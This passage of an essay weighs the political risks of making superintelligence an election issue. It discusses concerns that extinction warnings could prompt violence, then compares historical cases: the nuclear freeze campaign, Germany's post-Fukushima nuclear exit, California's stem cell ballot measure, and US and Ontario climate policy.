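Critics can argue that warnings of imminent extinction make violence look justified, since one attack seems minor compared with everyone dying. Some campaigners have strengthened this criticism by what they have said. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman about two weeks after he became its head of public engagement, when recordings emerged of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would want to shut the laboratories down.

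Transformer argues the opposite, that political organising gives frightened and angry people something better to do than commit violence. Its main evidence is the climate movement, which has warned of an existential danger for decades without the attacks on oil executives one might expect if such warnings reliably led to violence. The comparison is reasonable but inexact, because few climate campaigners say that a handful of named people could kill everyone within a few years.

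The attack isn't strong evidence for either side. If the man police arrested was responsible, contact with a peaceful organisation didn't prevent it. But millions of people have heard the warnings about extinction, and almost none have turned to violence. People would also have heard those warnings if peaceful groups had stayed silent, since the heads of the AI companies have issued them too.

Violence would probably also lose the cause votes. *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow's study of American protests in the 1960s, found that counties near nonviolent protests for black civil rights moved towards the Democrats by about 1.6 to 2.5%. Wasow also used rainfall in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King, to estimate that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%. Riots in many cities are very different from an attack on one house, and some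 people online cheered the attack on Altman's. Even so, politicians who oppose regulation could use another attack to shift the debate to public order.

Organising is a convincing alternative to violence only if people think it can work. A frightened 20-year-old who sees no difference between the candidates has little reason to wait for an election.

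## What happened when earlier technologies became election issues

Public attention to a problem often fades before anyone has solved it. The economist Anthony Downs, in *Up and down with ecology* (1972), called this the "issue-attention cycle" and divided it into five stages:

1. A problem worries experts, but the public takes little notice.
2. Something dramatic happens. The public becomes alarmed, and confident that society can fix the problem quickly.
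3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. They get discouraged, frightened or bored, and interest falls.
5. Another issue takes over. The old one returns to the news now and then, and agencies set up at the peak usually carry on.

Downs expected the public to lose interest in a problem when most people don't suffer from it themselves, when a majority or a powerful minority benefits from its cause, and when it no longer makes exciting news. Nobody yet suffers from superintelligence, and many people would like the medicines and profits it might bring. On this reasoning, voters would lose interest once they saw what they would give up under a pause.

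A short burst of attention can still matter if it leaves an agency or a law behind. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In the five policy areas where the comparison was possible, such activity was on average 66% higher after its peak decade than before it. The government was also taking on more work in general, which may explain part of the difference.

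### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze resembles the campaign against superintelligence more than most earlier campaigns over technology do, because it concerned a worldwide catastrophe that had not happened and needed the agreement of a rival power. In April 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg published a four-page proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The campaign grew because relations with Moscow were getting worse and members of the Reagan administration talked openly about fighting a nuclear war; no nuclear accident or attack had set it off. In June 1982 it drew nearly a million people to a rally in New York, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

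That autumn ten states voted on the freeze, and nine approved it. In New Jersey, two-thirds of voters said yes (Ballotpedia, *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*). These votes had little legal force. California's measure, which passed with 52%, required only that the governor write to the president and other officials (UC Law SF, 1982).

In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. Supporters claimed that they gained 20 to 30 seats in the November elections, according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*. Any such gain is hard to separate from the effect of a recession that had pushed unemployment above 10%. The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze* reported a CBS finding that 55% of new House members favoured a freeze, compared with 49% of incumbents. Among roughly 80 new members, that six-point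 difference amounts to about five votes. The gain was larger if the members who left had been more opposed to a freeze than the average member.

The House passed a nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but opponents had added so many amendments that both sides claimed victory. Members could vote for it and still fund the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate later set the freeze aside by 58 to 40. The next year, campaigners asked Congress to cut off money for new weapons. This would have had real force, and they lost the support of some members who had voted for the resolution.

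Polls in 1983 found average support of 72% for a nuclear freeze. The Democrats put a version of the freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan won 49 states. In *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Maar gives two reasons why the issue did not decide the election. Politicians had used the campaign's popularity to win votes while weakening its proposal, and in 1983 Reagan announced a plan for a missile shield, which offered frightened voters another response to their fear. In the weighted distance model, Reagan had narrowed the gap between the parties without accepting the freeze.

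Arms control came later, with a 1987 treaty between Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to eliminate a whole class of missiles, and a 1991 treaty that cut long-range weapons. Wittner, who is sympathetic to the campaign, gives it much of the credit. Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won" within weeks of the freeze resolution reaching Congress. In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control "remains an issue", he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Other historians think Reagan had wanted to abolish them anyway, and he had no willing partner until Gorbachev took power in 1985. *Efficacy of AI activism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guesses that protest raised the probability of Reagan's change of course by 20 to 40 percentage points, but raised the probability of the later treaties by only 5 to 15. Its author spent a few hours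 on each case and has joined protests against AI.

Specialists disagreed about the freeze. Some supporters of arms control thought it would take years to negotiate and distract from a treaty that the two countries had already signed but the Senate had not ratified. Others shared these doubts but backed the campaign as a way to push Reagan into talks. If they were right, an unworkable demand can still be useful, provided that someone else later negotiates a better version.

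The agreements outlasted several governments, but the United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, and the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

### Fukushima and the German exit

An accident can draw voters' attention to a technology within days. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, 16 days before the German state of Baden-Württemberg voted. *Green governments* (Potrafke and Wüthrich, 2020) cites a poll, begun the day before the accident, that put the governing conservatives and liberals ahead of the Social Democrats and Greens by 48% to 43%. The governing parties lost the election by 47.3% to 44.3%, an eight-point shift in the margin. The Greens doubled their 2006 share of the vote and led a German state government for the first time, ending 58 years of conservative rule.

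Fukushima wasn't the only cause. People in Baden-Württemberg had spent a year arguing over a new railway station in Stuttgart, and the state's premier, Stefan Mappus, was unpopular. But Mappus had also been a prominent defender of nuclear power, and a German study of the election, *Die baden-württembergische Landtagswahl vom 27. März 2011*, identifies the nuclear exit as the campaign's most important issue. A survey cited in OSW's *Elections to regional parliaments* (2011) found that 148,000 voters, about 3% of the total, had switched from the two governing parties to the Greens. Some had probably decided to switch before the accident.

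In October 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's national government had extended the lives of Germany's reactors. Four days after the tsunami, without waiting for the election result, she suspended that policy and closed the oldest plants. In June, parliament voted to shut the rest by 2022. In *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions*, Meyer and Schoen (2015) compared voters' distance from Merkel's party with what it would have been if the party had kept its old position. They concluded that the reversal attracted no new voters but prevented a considerable loss. In May 2011, 72% of Germans did not find the reversal credible. But 60% of the party's own supporters, the voters it risked losing, found it credible, compared with about 12% of opposition supporters.

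Merkel could move so fast because the policy already existed. The Social Democrats and Greens had enacted a phase-out in 2001, and the Greens had campaigned against nuclear power for three decades. Britain and France kept their reactors after the same accident.

Experts disagreed about whether the exit was wise. An ethics commission appointed by Merkel recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade, although the government's reactor safety advisers had found German plants fairly robust against floods and power cuts. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Coal replaced much of the lost electricity, and most of the cost came from deaths caused by air pollution, a less visible danger than the nuclear one voters had reacted to in the news.

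Germany's exit from nuclear power has survived changes of government. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of a gas shortage. The conservatives returned to power in 2025 after criticising the closures, but their coalition agreement contained no plan to reopen the plants. By then, reopening them would have been slow and expensive.

The Greens' victory had less effect in Baden-Württemberg itself. Potrafke and Wüthrich compared the state with a weighted average of other German states that had followed a similar path before 2011. They found no sign that the Green-led government had cut carbon emissions or raised the overall use of renewable energy by 2015, and wind power's share was lower than in the comparison. The government faced opposition to turbines from conservationists and residents, and the Greens lacked majorities on most local councils.

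### California's stem cell vote

Californians used an election to speed up a technology. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but scientists usually obtain them by destroying human embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had diabetes, led the campaign for a state programme to fund the research that the federal government would not. On November 2, 2004, 59% of California voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for the research, set up an agency to distribute the money, and added a right to do such research to the state constitution.

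Bush's decision had drawn attention to the subject, and a well-funded campaign turned it into a ballot measure within about three years. The national parties disagreed, and the Democratic candidate, John Kerry, promised to lift Bush's limits. But California's Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, endorsed the measure.

Voters accepted a large cost for treatments that might be decades away, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes they will act on distant technology. But most voters knew someone with diabetes, Parkinson's disease or another illness that the research might cure, which gave the campaign an advantage that opponents of superintelligence lack.

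Most biologists welcomed the money, but the agency's board included people from the institutions that received its grants. A 2012 review by the Institute of Medicine praised the programme but urged changes to reduce such conflicts of interest. By 2007 researchers could make similar cells from adult skin, which avoided much of the ethical dispute and weakened the original reason for a separate state programme. No embryonic stem cell treatment had won approval by 2020, when Californians voted for another $5.5 billion, this time with only 51% in favour.

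The agency has outlasted several governors because the constitution protects it. Federal policy was much less stable. Bush vetoed two bills to loosen his limits, and Barack Obama removed those limits by executive order in 2009.

### Climate change

Climate change has been on the political agenda longer than the other three, and in the United States it has become much more partisan. It reached a wide public in the hot summer of 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate that warming had begun. George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised that year to act on it. In the late 1990s Gallup still found Republicans and Democrats about equally likely to say that the effects of warming had begun. By 2008 the share of Democrats who said so was more than 30 percentage points higher than the share of Republicans.

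Concern about climate change rose, but laws came slowly and did not last. In 2009 a bill to cap carbon emissions passed the House by 219 to 212, with eight Republican votes, but did not pass the Senate. Congress passed a major climate law in 2022 without a single Republican vote, and Republicans repealed much of it three years later. The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice. Economists have mostly favoured a tax on carbon, but the 2022 law relied on subsidies, which are easier to pass because voters notice their cost less.

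A prominent issue doesn't always divide parties this quickly. Only a handful of British MPs voted against the Climate Change Act in 2008, and governments of both main parties kept it. That consensus lasted until 2025, when the Conservatives promised to repeal the law.

Even a popular policy can lose votes in places where people feel its drawbacks. In 2009, Ontario's Liberal government passed a law that encouraged companies to build wind farms and took away local councils' power to stop them. *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (Stokes 2015) compared the 2011 election results in areas with and without turbines. Such comparisons are usually misleading because developers avoid places likely to resist, but in Ontario companies mostly built where the wind was strong, which has little to do with politics.

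The Ontario Liberals' vote was 4 to 10% lower where companies had built or proposed a turbine, and the effect extended about three kilometres from the site. The federal Liberals, who had no part in the law, lost little support in the same places, so voters seem to have known which party was responsible. Stokes puts the total loss at about 6,050 votes, or roughly 0.14% of those cast. But the provincial government had fallen one seat short of a majority, and newspapers blamed the turbines. The government effectively stopped approving new ones, although 90% of Ontarians in a 2010 poll had supported wind power in their region. A Conservative government repealed the law after winning in 2018, but kept the province's coal plants closed.

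The same technology can also win votes. *Not in My Backyard*, a summary of research on US congressional elections, reports that new wind turbines brought large gains for Democratic candidates. One possible reason for the difference is that American landowners and counties often earn money from turbines and have more say over where they are built.

### What the cases suggest about salience

| Case | What made it salient | Experts on the policy | Result | How long it lasted |
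|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze | A campaign, over about two years | Split | No freeze, but arms treaties from 1987 | Decades; the main treaties have now ended |
| German nuclear exit | An accident, in days, after decades of campaigning | Split; later costs were high | All reactors closed by 2023 | Survived changes of government |
| Proposition 71 | A president's decision and a campaign, over about three years | Mostly favourable | $3 billion for research | Renewed in 2020 |
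| Climate change, US | Scientists' warnings and, later, party conflict, over decades | Favourable on the aim, less so on the means | Major law in 2022 | Largely repealed in 2025 |

Those who want superintelligence to become salient can point out that politicians responded in every case, sometimes before anyone had voted. Merkel responded in four days, and Reagan changed his language within weeks. A majority did not have to vote on the issue, either. In Ontario, a few thousand angry people were enough, which fits the idea of an issue public.

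These cases also support some of the fears. The Ontario voters got a policy that most of the province didn't want, and Germany's exit from nuclear power probably caused more harm through coal smoke than it prevented. Congress turned a clear demand for a freeze into a resolution that meant little, much as Leicht would expect.

His prediction that salience makes policy volatile fits American climate policy but not the German exit or Proposition 71. Germany closed reactors and Proposition 71 amended the state constitution, and later politicians found both hard to undo. A pause on advanced AI would be easy to reverse, because a company could resume training as soon as a new government allowed it. Campaigners who won a pause would need to add something more durable, such as a treaty or a regulator with its own powers.

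Whether an issue becomes partisan seems to depend on how the other side reacts. Merkel adopted her opponents' position on nuclear power, which removed much of the conflict over it. American Republicans moved away from their opponents' position on climate change, and the gap between the parties grew. If that pattern holds for AI, whether the second party can agree without embarrassment matters more than which party raises superintelligence first.

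Accidents do most to change policy when a proposal is ready and an organised group is waiting to push it. They don't have to involve the technology itself. Europeans turned against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, although the crops had harmed nobody. "Mad cow" disease, which had nothing to do with genetic modification, had already destroyed much of their trust in food regulators. *Go mobilize*, a study of the campaign against the crops, describes such "trigger events" as crucial to Europe's turn towards stricter rules. Most scientific bodies have since judged approved modified crops as safe as conventional ones, so public alarm can also produce lasting rules against a danger that experts doubt.

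### The missing cases

All four technologies became election issues, so comparing them can't show what would have happened if they hadn't. A fair test would include technologies that governments dealt with quietly, but those rarely appear in histories of elections. In the 1980s governments agreed on a treaty to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Consumers and campaigners had pressed for action, but the issue didn't decide any major election, and every country eventually ratified the treaty. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California set safety rules for genetic engineering before most voters had heard of it.

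These two problems may have been easier to solve, which would make their success weaker evidence for keeping technology out of campaigns. The chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and the biologists were mostly regulating themselves. Difficult subjects, with large profits at stake and real disagreement, are more likely to become election issues and also more likely to go badly wherever they are settled. Comparing ozone with climate change could therefore make elections look more harmful than they are.

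Some cases are also missing from this history. Dangerous technologies that spread because voters never noticed them are hard to list, and where campaigners stopped a technology early, people may now assume it was never viable. One reader of *Efficacy of AI activism* adds that successful protests tend to be short, which makes them easier to forget than campaigns that fail for years.

Historians could reduce the bias by choosing cases before knowing how they ended. For example, they could list every technology that a leading scientific academy warned about between 1950 and 2000, record which ones became election issues, and compare what happened to those with what happened to the rest. Even then, none of the technologies on the list would have been able to improve itself while voters were deciding what to do about it.
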